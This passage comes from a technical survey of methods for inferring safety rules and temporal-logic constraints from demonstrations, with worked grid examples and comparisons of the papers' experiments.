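- The agent then takes each action with probability e^(Q − V).

When θ is zero, the agent acts at random, and as θ grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. A binary search finds the θ that gives the observed success rate. In the corridor example, θ is about 4.4 and the agent takes the right corridor in 10% of runs, as it should.

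The correction also removes one kind of spurious rule. Suppose the labels record whether a randomly flickering lamp is on, and it happened to be on at every step of the three demonstrations. Under the 2017 formula, "the lamp must be on at every step" has q = 1/8 and scores 2.08 per demonstration, far more than the true rule. In the causal model no action affects the lamp, so adding the rule changes neither the predicted behaviour nor the score. The correction keeps the ban on a second green, because the agent controls whether it enters green.

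### Encoding the planning problem

Since the rule may depend on the whole run, a direct calculation needs a tree with one leaf per possible run. With four actions and two outcomes of the wind at each step, ten steps give 8¹⁰ leaves, more than a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid building this tree. They write the agent's actions and the environment's random events as sequences of bits, so whether a run satisfies the rule becomes a yes/no function of those bits. A binary decision diagram stores such a function compactly by skipping choices that make no difference and merging branches with identical futures. The values can be computed directly on the diagram, with a correction of k ln 2 wherever it skips k of the agent's binary choices.

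They prove that the diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the run. The bound also depends on the number of environment states, automaton states, actions and random outcomes, but it is still polynomial, whereas the tree grows exponentially.

The experiment used an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32. Six unlabelled demonstrations showed the three-part task from the earlier study, now with a limit of ten steps. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time. The diagrams had at most 1,913 nodes, and each took two seconds or less to build. The table gives the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under each candidate, relative to a rule that allows everything.

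| Candidate | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Everything allowed | 0 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| **All three parts (true task)** | 27 |

The true task ranked first by a wide margin despite the failed run, but the two prohibitions, separately and together, ranked below no rule at all. This is probably because an agent whose only task was to avoid hazards would stay well away from them, while these demonstrators went past them to reach the recharging tile. A prohibition became credible only when combined with the goal that gave the demonstrators a reason to go near the hazard. Learning a safety automaton on its own is therefore difficult, because the candidates must also describe the expert's goal.

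Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also compared the two models on a single failed demonstration, assuming a success rate of 0.9. The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as the lava rule alone, recharging alone or no rule. The 2017 model gave the true task a relative log-likelihood of −3.17, the lowest of the four candidates.

All of this covered eight candidate rules that the researchers had written down. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to generate better candidates and how to set the prior. They regard a prior as essential to avoid overfitting, but warn that it can make the search much harder by outweighing the regularities in the likelihood that make shortcuts possible.

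### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

Listing candidates is impractical for automata, because there are infinitely many of them and nobody knows in advance how much memory the rule needs. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, therefore generate candidates from the demonstrations themselves. Their method uses two existing programs as black boxes. One is a planner, which takes a candidate task and returns the maximum causal entropy policy for it. The other learns automata from labelled examples, meaning runs that someone has marked as allowed or forbidden. Here nobody marks them, and the search invents the labels as it goes:

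1. The automaton learner proposes a small automaton that agrees with the labels collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. The planner works out how an agent with this task would behave. The surprise of the demonstrations is minus the logarithm of their probability under that policy.
3. For each point where a run could depart from the demonstrated path, the program calculates how the surprise would change if departing there were worth more to the agent.
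4. The program picks one of these points, favouring those with a large effect, and samples a likely run that departs there. If departing looks too attractive and the candidate allows the run, the program labels the run forbidden. If departing looks too unattractive and the candidate forbids the run, the program labels it allowed.
5. The new label joins the collection, replacing any earlier label for the same run, and the loop starts again.

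In the paper's main example, the candidate task is to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. The wind blows the expert into water, and the expert then goes to a drying tile first, although a direct route to the recharging tile was open. This detour is surprising under the candidate task, so the program samples the direct route and labels it forbidden. A small automaton that rejects "water, then recharge" but accepts "water, drying, recharge" contains the missing rule. Similarly, in the running example, if an expert wanted to reach blue and went round by green, the program would label the direct route forbidden.

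A conjectured label can be wrong, so the search must be able to undo it. Each candidate has an energy, equal to its description length plus a weight times the surprise of the demonstrations under it. The description length acts as the prior and depends mostly on the number of arrows between different states. The search uses simulated annealing, which always replaces the current candidate with a new one of lower energy. If the new candidate's energy is higher by ΔU, the search accepts it with probability exp(−ΔU/T), where the temperature T falls from about 100 to 1 over a hundred iterations. The search therefore accepts an increase of 10 about 90% of the time at the start and almost never at the end. Every ten iterations, it also returns to one of the best candidates so far.

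The method assumes that no two actions in the same state have identical effects. If two do, a run that appears to differ from the demonstration may have exactly the same effects, and the program may label the expert's own behaviour forbidden. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating actions as identical until some candidate task distinguishes them.

They ran two experiments on an 8-by-8 grid, with a planning horizon of 15 steps. In one, the program received two complete demonstrations and searched all automata over four tile colours. In the other, it received one incomplete demonstration and searched only automata that already required recharging and avoiding lava. One rival went through automata in order of size. The other was the same search with its departure points chosen at random. The full method found low-energy automata in fewer iterations than either rival, and in the second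 experiment it needed fewer than six. In running time the gains were smaller, at least in the first experiment:

| Experiment | Full method | Random departure points | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations, all automata | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One incomplete demonstration, partly known task | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

In both experiments the best automaton included the drying rule, and in the first it also included the rule that lava is fatal. Neither automaton matched the true one exactly, because some differences between tasks had no effect on behaviour in this grid within 15 steps.

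The researchers deleted neutral tiles from the labelled examples and merged repeated colours into one, which helped by steering the search away from automata that count. In the running example, this would make "no blue in the first two steps" impossible to express, and would stop a ban on a second green from applying to an agent that left green for neutral floor and came back. These changes remove wrong rules, but they would also remove a true rule that limits how many steps the agent may spend in blue.

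### Candidates, labels and the meaning of random

One objection to this view is that the rule it chooses depends on the list of candidates, the labels, and a model of what random actions would do, none of which the demonstrations supply.

The choice of candidate rules matters most. As the running example showed, the rule that allows only the demonstrated traces scores highest of all, so the score is useful only if the grammar, the cap on size or the prior excludes that rule. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) makes the related point that methods for learning temporal formulas from allowed traces alone are either slow, because there are so many formulas, or confined to a few templates.

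Describing the task in ordinary language is one way to narrow the choice without writing a grammar. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) adds a language model to Demonstration Informed Specification Search. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions such as whether visiting a red tile and then a blue one is acceptable, but it does not write the automaton. With no questions allowed, the original search ran out of iterations before reaching the energy of the true automaton. With up to 32 questions per iteration, many runs found exactly the right automaton. Even when the prompt stated every rule, the program still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations.

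Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results, because without that option it made up answers about cases the description did not cover. The experiments used a single grid and the open model Mixtral-8x7B, so they give little evidence of how often stronger models would make this mistake. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also point out that a language model's common sense could add rules nobody intended, which is a risk when the real rule is subtle or counter-intuitive.

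A missed sensor reading can turn the expert's ngb into nnb, which looks like a violation. The random-action score would wrongly treat it as a slip by the expert. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, handle such errors without probabilities. For each recorded trace, they collect the traces that differ from it in a few places, then look for the smallest formula consistent with at least one trace in each collection. With one changed label allowed, the true zone rule fits the recording nnb, because ngb differs from it by one label. In their tests, when the traces were uncertain, this method's formulas were closer to the true ones than those of existing methods.

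The model of random actions affects the ranking of rules that are not nested. With equally likely labels, "no blue in the first two steps" scored 0.81 and the true rule 0.66. If both zones are small instead, a random agent might be in green 10% of the time, in blue 10% and on neutral floor 80%. With the same three demonstrations, the true rule then scores 0.28 and "no blue in the first two steps" 0.21. The ban on a second green still scores highest, at 0.32. So an error in the environment model can change which rule the learner returns, even when the recordings are perfect.

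Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, tested the choice of baseline directly. Their rules concern where people put objects in a box, such as "every orange touches another orange", and have no temporal part. They credit the 2017 method for the idea but use it as a test on each rule. Their program finds rules that all the demonstrations satisfy, estimates the probability that baseline placements would satisfy each rule by chance, and keeps every rule for which that probability is below 0.05. The baseline was random placements for 20 participants and placements by people who had received no instructions for another 15. Participants' ratings of the resulting arrangements did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.87). With so few people, this is modest evidence that random placements are an adequate substitute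 for uninstructed human ones, and it may not apply to a robot moving across a floor, where people's ordinary movements are far from random.

The study also supports learning from demonstrations over asking people to write rules. Participants had seen arrangements that followed 12 rules. The program recovered each rule from between 74% and 100% of participants' own demonstrations, while the share who wrote a given rule correctly in the formal language ranged from 0 to 86%. These figures count missing rules but not extra rules that participants never intended, which are the error to expect from a method that favours narrow rules. In the running example with three demonstrations, the 0.05 cutoff would reject the true rule, which three random traces would all satisfy with probability 0.14, and keep the ban on a second green, at 0.03. With five demonstrations, the program would keep the true rule,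 but it would also keep the ban and enforce both, so the learned rule would still be too strict.

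## View three: choose the rule that explains the reward the expert gave up

In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's grid experiment, the ban on lava became credible only when the candidate task also included the goal that drew the demonstrators past the lava. On the third view, the learner knows the reward from the start, works out what an agent pursuing only that reward would do, and compares this with what the expert did. If the expert passed up reward that was easy to collect, a prohibition is a likely explanation, but the absence of behavior the expert had no reason to show is not evidence of a rule against it. Baert and colleagues relied on the same idea when they discarded prohibitions that a reward-seeking agent rarely broke.

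### The shortcut the expert did not take

Suppose that in the running example the expert must reach a door on the far side of the blue zone and loses one point per step. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only four routes lead there. The straight route takes three steps and crosses blue, with the trace nbn. The expert always takes a five-step detour that passes through green before crossing blue, with the trace ngnbn. An eight-step route enters green twice before crossing blue, and a nine-step route goes around both zones.

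Suppose the expert usually picks high-reward routes but sometimes picks worse ones, so that the probability of each route is proportional to e raised to its reward. The table lists these probabilities under three rules.

| Route | Reward | No rule | True rule | True rule and no second green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through blue | −3 | 87.4% | 0 | 0 |
| **Through green, then blue (expert)** | −5 | 11.8% | 93.6% | 98.2% |
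| Green twice, then blue | −8 | 0.6% | 4.7% | 0 |
| Round both zones | −9 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The true rule makes the expert's choice 7.9 times as likely, because it removes the route that an unconstrained agent would nearly always take. Adding the spurious ban on a second visit to green raises the likelihood by only a further factor of 1.05. Under the random-action score, each demonstration favoured that ban by a factor of 1.75, since an agent moving at random often enters green twice. An agent trying to reach the door quickly seldom does, so the absence of a second visit is weak evidence for the ban.

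The same reasoning fails when the expert can obey the rule without giving up any reward. If green lay on the shortest way to the door, experts with and without the rule would take the same route, so no number of trips to that door would reveal the rule.

### Maximum-likelihood constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into an algorithm. They use the same noisy model as the table. If R(ξ) is the total reward of a run ξ, the run's probability is

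P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all the runs that the constraints allow. A new constraint removes some runs, which makes Z smaller and every remaining run more likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the largest share of an unconstrained agent's probable runs without removing any demonstration.

Taken literally, this criterion has the same flaw as the tightest rule and the random-action score. If the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best choice is always to forbid everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time, each of which bans a single state, action or feature of the environment:

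1. For each possible ban, the program calculates what share of the runs it currently expects would break the ban at least once.
2. Among the bans that every demonstration respects, it adopts the one with the largest share.
3. It recalculates the expected runs with this ban in place and repeats the search.
4. It stops when the next ban would bring the expected runs only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

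The stopping rule keeps small coincidences from adding up. With fifty trips to the door, the spurious ban on a second green would make the demonstrations about 11 times as likely, which looks like solid evidence. The divergence depends only on the share of trips that take each route, so it does not grow with the number of trips. In the example, the true rule lowers the divergence by 2.07, and the spurious ban lowers it by a further 0.05. At the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose for their experiments, the program would adopt the true rule and stop.

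Adding bans greedily can miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that after any number of steps, the chosen bans remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

The first test used a 9-by-9 grid where the agent loses reward for distance travelled. From 100 demonstrations, the program found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, all of them real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the opposite bottom corner would almost never make that move anyway. The program found more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor, which the program divided into one-foot squares. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the floor without the obstacle. The program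 located the obstacle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three squares where there was nothing to avoid.

These constraints have no memory. In the example, the rule cannot be a ban on the blue zone, because the expert crosses it. The calculation in the table works only if someone adds product states such as "in blue, before green" to the list of possible bans. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their algorithm could be extended to rules about history, because it already tracks which features a run has encountered. They require every demonstration to obey the rule, so one violation eliminates the true rule. Their formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, it has the weakness that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia corrected in the 2017 model.

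According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later methods still generally assume the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the expert's behavior. Preferring few constraints is nearly the opposite of the first view, which is to choose the rule that forbids the most.

### A game between constraints and policies

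Listing every possible ban is impossible when states are continuous, as they are for most robots. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace the list with a game between two players. Write J(π, r) for the average total reward of policy π, J(π, c) for its average total cost under constraint c, and π_E for the expert's policy. The game looks for the policy that solves

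minimise J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate c.

The policy should earn as much reward as possible while being at least as safe as the expert under every constraint that might be the true one. The policy player and the constraint player take turns. The policy player finds the highest-reward policy whose cost under the current constraint is no greater than the expert's. The constraint player then picks the constraint that penalises all the policies found so far most heavily relative to the expert.

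In the running example, suppose the agent may also stand still for a step, and the game starts without a constraint. The policy player takes the straight route, nbn. The constraint player might respond with "no blue on the second step", which the expert obeys. The policy player then waits one step before crossing blue, nnbn, and finishes in four steps, still faster than the expert's five. Both "no blue before green" and "no blue in the first three steps" forbid these two runs. Under the second rule, the fastest run is nnnbn, which takes five steps and ties with the expert, so reward no longer distinguishes the two rules. The game discards the wrong one only if the policy player happens to try waiting instead of copying the expert's route.

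Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint proposed during the game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. The researchers do not claim to recover the true constraint. The proof requires the true constraint to be among the candidates, but it does not require the expert to be optimal.

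A constraint learned from a single task tends to be too strict. Many training algorithms reward an agent for keeping its behaviour varied, so the agent visits every reachable state now and then. The constraint player can then gain by forbidding every state that the expert never visited, which brings back the ban on a second visit to green. To address this, Kim and colleagues pool demonstrations from several tasks that share one constraint but have different rewards. An expert whose task leads through green twice would show that the second visit is harmless.

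Kim and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as one violation. Each of ten tasks had its own start and goal, and the expert's runs avoided the walls. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them did not help, but learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze. In simpler tests, with a single limit on speed or position, one task was enough because the researchers allowed only constraints linear in the relevant quantity. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the game no longer recovered the limit exactly, although the trained policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward. They also give conditions under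 which a learned constraint carries over to unseen tasks.

### Temporal formulas from nearly optimal demonstrations

Both of these methods learn costs on single states and actions. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, apply the idea to temporal formulas. They measure runs by cost, such as path length, and assume that each demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any run that satisfies the true formula. Any run with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then break the formula. The learner thus obtains forbidden traces, which the first view lacks, without anyone demonstrating a violation.

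The search alternates between two programs. The first finds the smallest formula that accepts the demonstrations and rejects all the forbidden runs collected so far. The second looks for a run that satisfies this formula but earns more reward than the true rule should allow. If it finds one, the search adds that run to the forbidden list and repeats. If it finds none, the formula explains the reward the expert gave up.

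Whether a shorter route is evidence of a rule depends on δ. The expert takes five steps to reach the door. If δ is 0.5, any run shorter than 3.33 steps must be forbidden, including the straight route of three. If δ is 0.7, the limit falls to 2.94 steps, so the straight route may be allowed and the expert may just have been inefficient. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations.

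Preferring the smallest formula removes the ban on a second green, because the ban lengthens the formula without excluding any higher-reward run. But the smallest formula may not be a safety rule. "Visit green at some point" also explains the detour to the door and is shorter than the zone rule. Only a run that never enters green, such as nnn on an errand elsewhere, would show that the visit is optional.

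Chou and colleagues describe a case where obeying a rule about order does not lengthen the route. A robot must fetch a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to a goal. On one floor plan the coffee machine lies on the way to the goal, so the shortest route visits them in the right order whether or not the order is required. From that demonstration alone, their program learned that the mug must come before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine must come before the goal. On a second floor plan the robot had to double back for the coffee, so its route was longer than if it had visited the goal first. With both demonstrations, the program found the full rule on its second attempt.

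In a harder test, a robot arm had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup, and then keep it upright while taking it to a customer. The researchers recorded two human demonstrations of the task in virtual reality. With δ at 0.7, the program's first two formulas did not require pressing the button before grasping the cup, and lower-cost runs that reached for the cup first exposed the mistake. The third formula was the intended one. Each round took about 30 minutes. The formula left out an irrelevant hand-off area that both demonstrations passed through, because passing through it added no cost and requiring it would only have made the formula longer.

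In the last experiment, the learner also did not know part of the cost function. A simulated drone had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it, and the learner had to infer the regions, the formula and the weights in the cost function. After one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the regions. It got the structure of the formula right after two demonstrations and the weights right after four. Chou and colleagues prove that their search returns the shortest formula under which the demonstrations are optimal, if one exists. The proof assumes a planner that always finds a lower-cost run when there is one, but for complicated robots they used a faster planner without that property.

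### What the methods assume

| Method | Form of the rule | Reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Banned states, actions and features | Known, or learned from runs without the constraint | Usually picks good runs; never breaks the rule |
| Kim and colleagues | A cost on states and actions, from a chosen class | Known for every task | Need not be optimal; its own cost sets the budget |
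| Chou and colleagues | A temporal formula | Known cost function, or known up to its weights | Obeys the formula; cost within a known factor of the cheapest |
| Cho and colleagues | A temporal formula | Known | Never breaks the rule in a demonstration |

All four methods can infer a rule that doesn't exist if the reward is wrong. Suppose the expert avoids the straight route because the floor there is slippery, but the reward counts only steps. The detour then looks as if a rule prohibited the straight route. An expert who takes the long way out of habit produces the same evidence. Chou and colleagues allow for this through δ, but their method then ignores small sacrifices that a real rule caused. Kim and colleagues' guarantee still holds for a wasteful expert because it covers only the safety and reward of the trained policy, but the constraint behind that policy may forbid harmless things.

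### Constraint learning as reward inference

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that much of this machinery is unnecessary on a single task. Algorithms usually solve a constrained problem by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a number λ, from the reward, and adjusting λ until the agent respects the budget. Kim and colleagues' game therefore has three nested searches, for the cost c, for λ and for the policy.

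λ is redundant when the learner also chooses the cost. Only the product λc affects the agent, so a cost of 1 with λ at 2.5 has the same effect as a cost of 2.5 with λ at 1. In the running example, the straight route saves two points, so any penalty above 2 for entering blue before green makes the detour the better choice. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the search over λ can be dropped whenever the class of candidate costs includes every positive multiple of its members. If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner looks for a modified reward that the expert maximises.

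They report that this simpler method matched or beat earlier ones on a collection of simulated control tasks. They acknowledge that the proofs behind Kim and colleagues' guarantee no longer apply, because those proofs require a bounded class and a class that contains every multiple of a cost is unbounded. But they argue that the proofs already did not apply to the large neural networks that people use in practice.

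The result is about what a single task can reveal. When the task changes, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the two paths. Kim and colleagues scale the shared constraint separately for each task, and they give this as the reason that pooling the demonstrations and inferring one reward is not enough. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine whether a correction to the reward can replace a constraint. They find that the correction is less complex to learn but generalises less well.

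This objection applies less to a temporal formula, because the formula determines which runs are violations whatever penalty the training uses. In a new environment, the designer can keep the formula and let the algorithm find a new λ.

### Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning

Cho and colleagues combine Kim and colleagues' game with a search over temporal formulas. Their ideal objective is to find the formula φ that solves

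minimise over φ, maximise over π: E[R under π] − E[R under the expert],

where neither the policy π nor the expert ever breaks φ. For each formula, the inner step finds the best reward that an obedient agent could earn. The outer step picks the formula that leaves the least reward beyond what the expert earned. On the trip to the door, allowing everything leaves two points on the table, and the zone rule leaves none. The formula that allows only the expert's own run also leaves none, so this objective cannot separate the true rule from an over-strict one. It is also impractical, since it requires training a new policy for every formula.

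Cho and colleagues therefore alternate between two smaller objectives. In each round, the constraint player considers only formulas the expert never breaks, and picks the one that runs of all earlier policies break most often. The policy player then trains a new policy to earn the most reward it can without breaking that formula. Cho and colleagues say that alternating this way is meant to avoid needlessly conservative constraints. Forbidding behaviour that none of the policies tried does not make their runs break the formula more often.

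#### Searching over formula trees

The constraint player uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and simple comparisons at the ends, such as "the distance to blue is more than θ". A separate optimisation fits the thresholds θ.

The population starts with short formulas built from all five temporal operators. For the navigation tasks, where ten numbers describe the state, there are 860 of them, and Cho and colleagues keep only those for some of the ten numbers. They then add random variations. The score of a formula is the share of earlier policies' runs that break it, or zero if even one demonstration breaks it. The search therefore has no tolerance for a slip by the expert. To choose which formulas to combine, the program subtracts a penalty from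 this score:

penalty = ζ × (average score in the population) × (number of nodes − 2)²,

where ζ is a constant that the designer sets. Written as "green release not blue", the zone rule has three nodes, so the last factor is 1. Adding the ban on a second green brings the tree to about ten nodes and the factor to 64, while the score hardly changes, because few reward-seeking runs enter green twice. The penalty thus removes the spurious ban that a cap on automaton states could not. But "visit green at some point" has only two nodes and no penalty, so for the trip to the door it would beat the true rule here too.

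The program creates new formulas by swapping parts of two trees, replacing or deleting part of one tree, or inserting an extra operator. It stops when a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every run by the earlier policies, or after four or five rounds, depending on the task.

#### Training a policy under the formula

The program translates the formula into an automaton and trains the policy on product states, as in the hand-written case. A cost based only on whether the run broke the formula gives the agent little to learn from, so Cho and colleagues mix in a measure of how badly the run broke it. Going a metre into blue therefore gets a higher cost than going a centimetre in, up to a limit.

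They also spread the cost over the run. Many temporal formulas remain undecided until the run ends, and an agent can't tell from a cost that arrives only at the end which step was wrong. So each pair of product state and action gets the average cost of the stored runs that contain it. Suppose ten stored runs begin with the same neutral step, and four of them later break the formula at a cost of 1. That first step gets a cost of 0.4, although it is harmless. Stepping into blue before green occurs only in runs that break the rule, so it gets the full 1. Stepping into blue after green happens in a different product state, so it can keep a cost of 0. Spreading the cost is optional for a pure safety rule, because the automaton already marks the exact step where the violation happens.

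The algorithm adjusts λ during training and sets the budget just below what one violating run in a batch would add to the average. After each round, it carries forward only the runs that obeyed the current formula, so the next formula must forbid something the current one allows.

#### Choosing among the candidates

The game converges in theory, but Cho and colleagues stop after a limited number of rounds, each of which produces one formula and one policy. They compute each policy's actions at the states in the demonstrations, measure how far those actions are from the expert's, and return the formula whose policy comes closest. The choice therefore also depends on how well each policy trained, so a slightly wrong formula with a well-trained policy can be chosen over a correct formula with a poorly trained one.

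### The four benchmark tasks

Cho and colleagues used three simulated environments, one with two different rules. The table gives each rule and the number of demonstrations. Its last two columns describe one example of a learned formula per task. The researchers collected runs that obeyed each of these formulas and counted how many broke the true one.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Broke the true rule while obeying the learned one | Reward (expert = 1) |
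|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with zones | Always avoid red; avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation with visits | Visit red, then green, then blue | 20 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Inserting a peg into a shallow hole | Keep the peg against the hole once it is tilted, and against the gripper until it is in | 100 | 11.2% | 0.95 |

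Visiting three regions in order is not a safety rule. The agent can still go to red, green and blue after any start to a run, so there is no bad prefix and no step at which a violation happens. The first navigation rule is only partly a safety rule, because "until" also requires the agent to reach green.

#### Violation rates in training and in new environments

Three of the five competing methods, including Kim and colleagues' game, learn constraints that depend only on the current state and action. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, learn rewards and divide behaviour into stages, which gives them a limited form of memory. In the training environments, Cho and colleagues' method violated the true rule at the lowest rate on every task. Its highest violation rate in the navigation task with zones was 32.5%, which they report is 50.4% lower than that of Hier-AIRL, the best competing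 method there. On the wiping task, Hier-AIRL broke the rule in only 21% of runs, but it earned little reward.

The researchers then trained new policies under the learned formulas in changed environments. The navigation area was 1.5 times larger, with different zones. The surface to wipe was wavy, and the hole was tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10. Every other method broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on wiping, which often got stuck at the start and so had little chance to break the rule. Cho and colleagues' method again had the lowest violation rates, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of peg insertion runs.

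They give two reasons for that figure. A run counts as a violation if it breaks the rule for even one time step, and most of these violations were slight. The training method also treats the constraint as a weighted penalty, so in an unfamiliar setting the policy sometimes traded safety for reward. The table supports the second reason. Among peg runs that obeyed the learned formula, only 11.2% broke the true rule, so many of the failures in new environments probably came from policies that also broke the learned formula. The comparison is rough because the 11.2% describes one formula and the 63.3% covers five.

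These comparisons are weaker evidence for the formula search than they appear. Cho and colleagues gave every method the same features, such as the distance to the nearest blue region, and chose them to match the true rules, so the learner did not have to discover which facts mattered. The three other constraint-learning methods had no memory, so they could not have represented the rules however well they were trained. The experiments also include none of the methods that infer automata or formulas from demonstrations, such as those of Roy and colleagues or Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. They show that memory helps on tasks that need it, but they don't test whether this search finds better rules than those methods do.

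#### Runs that obey the learned rule

A run that obeys the learned formula but breaks the true one shows that the learned formula is too permissive. In the first navigation task, the learned formula was almost exact. It required the agent to stay at least 0.267 from blue until it came within 0.081 of green, while the true distances were 0.25 and 0.08. An agent that came no closer to green than 0.0805 could then go to blue without breaking the learned formula, but it would break the true one. The measured violations were tiny, which is consistent with this small error. In the ordered-visit task, violations were over a thousand times larger on average, which suggests that the agent sometimes missed a region entirely.

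The 0% violation rate on wiping does not prove that the learned formula matches the true one. The test covered only runs from one policy, and another policy might find a trace that the true rule forbids. The test also cannot detect a formula that is too strict, since a run that obeys a stricter rule will not break the true one. Lower reward is an indirect sign that the formula is too strict, but a policy can also earn less because it trained badly.

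Cho and colleagues transferred the peg formula to a real robot arm, with holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees. After four more hours of training for each hole, the arm inserted the peg and kept it in stable contact. They present these trials as demonstrations and report no violation rates.

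## View four: demonstrations alone should not decide what is safe

Under the first three views, the learner infers the rule from clues in the demonstrations, but those clues can be missing. An expert with no reason to go near blue gives up no reward by staying away, so its demonstrations are as consistent with no rule as with a strict one. Supporters of the fourth view want a person to supply the prohibition, either by stating it before learning starts or by answering questions about particular runs. The learner uses the demonstrations for the rest, such as the goal and how the expert prefers to reach it.

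### Merging states under a given prohibition

*Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints*, a 2021 conference paper by Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, presents the first approach, and their later journal article extends it to robots whose surroundings also move. The learner receives demonstrations and a safety property that a person has written in temporal logic, and returns a probabilistic automaton, whose transitions carry probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues assume that demonstrators repeat the behaviour they prefer, so more probable traces are preferred. The automaton allows any trace with a probability above zero.

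Learning starts from a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct prefix of the demonstrations and a count of the runs that pass through it. For the demonstrations nnn, ngb and gnb, the tree has nine nodes. All three runs share the start, two share the node n, and each of the other seven nodes belongs to a single run. This tree allows only the demonstrated traces. To generalise, the learner merges pairs of nodes, along with everything below them, when the evidence suggests that runs continue the same way from both. The algorithm ALERGIA compares how often runs take each label from the two nodes. MDI, which Watanabe and colleagues use, tries the merge and keeps it if a score for the whole automaton goes down.

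Three short runs are too few for ALERGIA's test to distinguish any two nodes, so it would merge all nine into one state that loops on n, g and b, which allows every trace. Watanabe and colleagues give this as a reason for requiring a safety property, which stands in for a potentially infinite set of forbidden demonstrations. For example, "no blue before green" rules out infinitely many traces without anyone having to record them.

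The learner translates the property into a safety automaton, runs each node's trace through it, and tags the node with the state the trace reaches. Two nodes may merge only if their tags match. In the running example, four nodes (the start, n, nn and nnn) have the tag "before green" and the other five have "after green". Making every permitted merge leaves two states. The first loops on n and moves to the second on g. The second loops on n and b. The first state has no transition for b, so the automaton correctly rejects nbg.

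The second state has no transition for g because no demonstration entered green twice, and merging never creates a transition for a label that no run took from any of the merged nodes. The learned rule is therefore "no blue before green and no second green", the same over-strict rule that the tightest-rule search returned. The given property prevents the rule from accepting forbidden traces, but it does not make the rule accept allowed traces that are missing from the demonstrations.

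### What the guarantee covers

Watanabe and colleagues prove that the learned automaton never accepts a trace that violates the given property. Every node of the tagged tree corresponds to one state of the safety automaton, and every transition in the tree has a matching transition there. Merging two nodes with the same tag preserves this correspondence, so by induction it holds in the final automaton. Every accepted trace therefore follows a path through the safety automaton that never reaches a violation. The proof applies to any algorithm that merges only nodes with the same tag, whatever its parameters.

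It assumes that no demonstration violates the property, and it covers nothing beyond the property. If the designer of the zone example wrote only "no blue on the first step", the nodes would fall into two groups, the start and everything else, and full merging would produce exactly that weak rule.

A simpler method with the same guarantee is to ignore the property while merging, then combine the result with the safety automaton and delete every transition that leads to a violation. In the running example this even yields the true rule, because the fully merged automaton had a transition for a second green. Watanabe and colleagues object that deleting transitions distorts the learned preferences, since the learner must rescale the remaining probabilities, which then no longer reflect how often the demonstrators made each choice.

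### What the experiments measured

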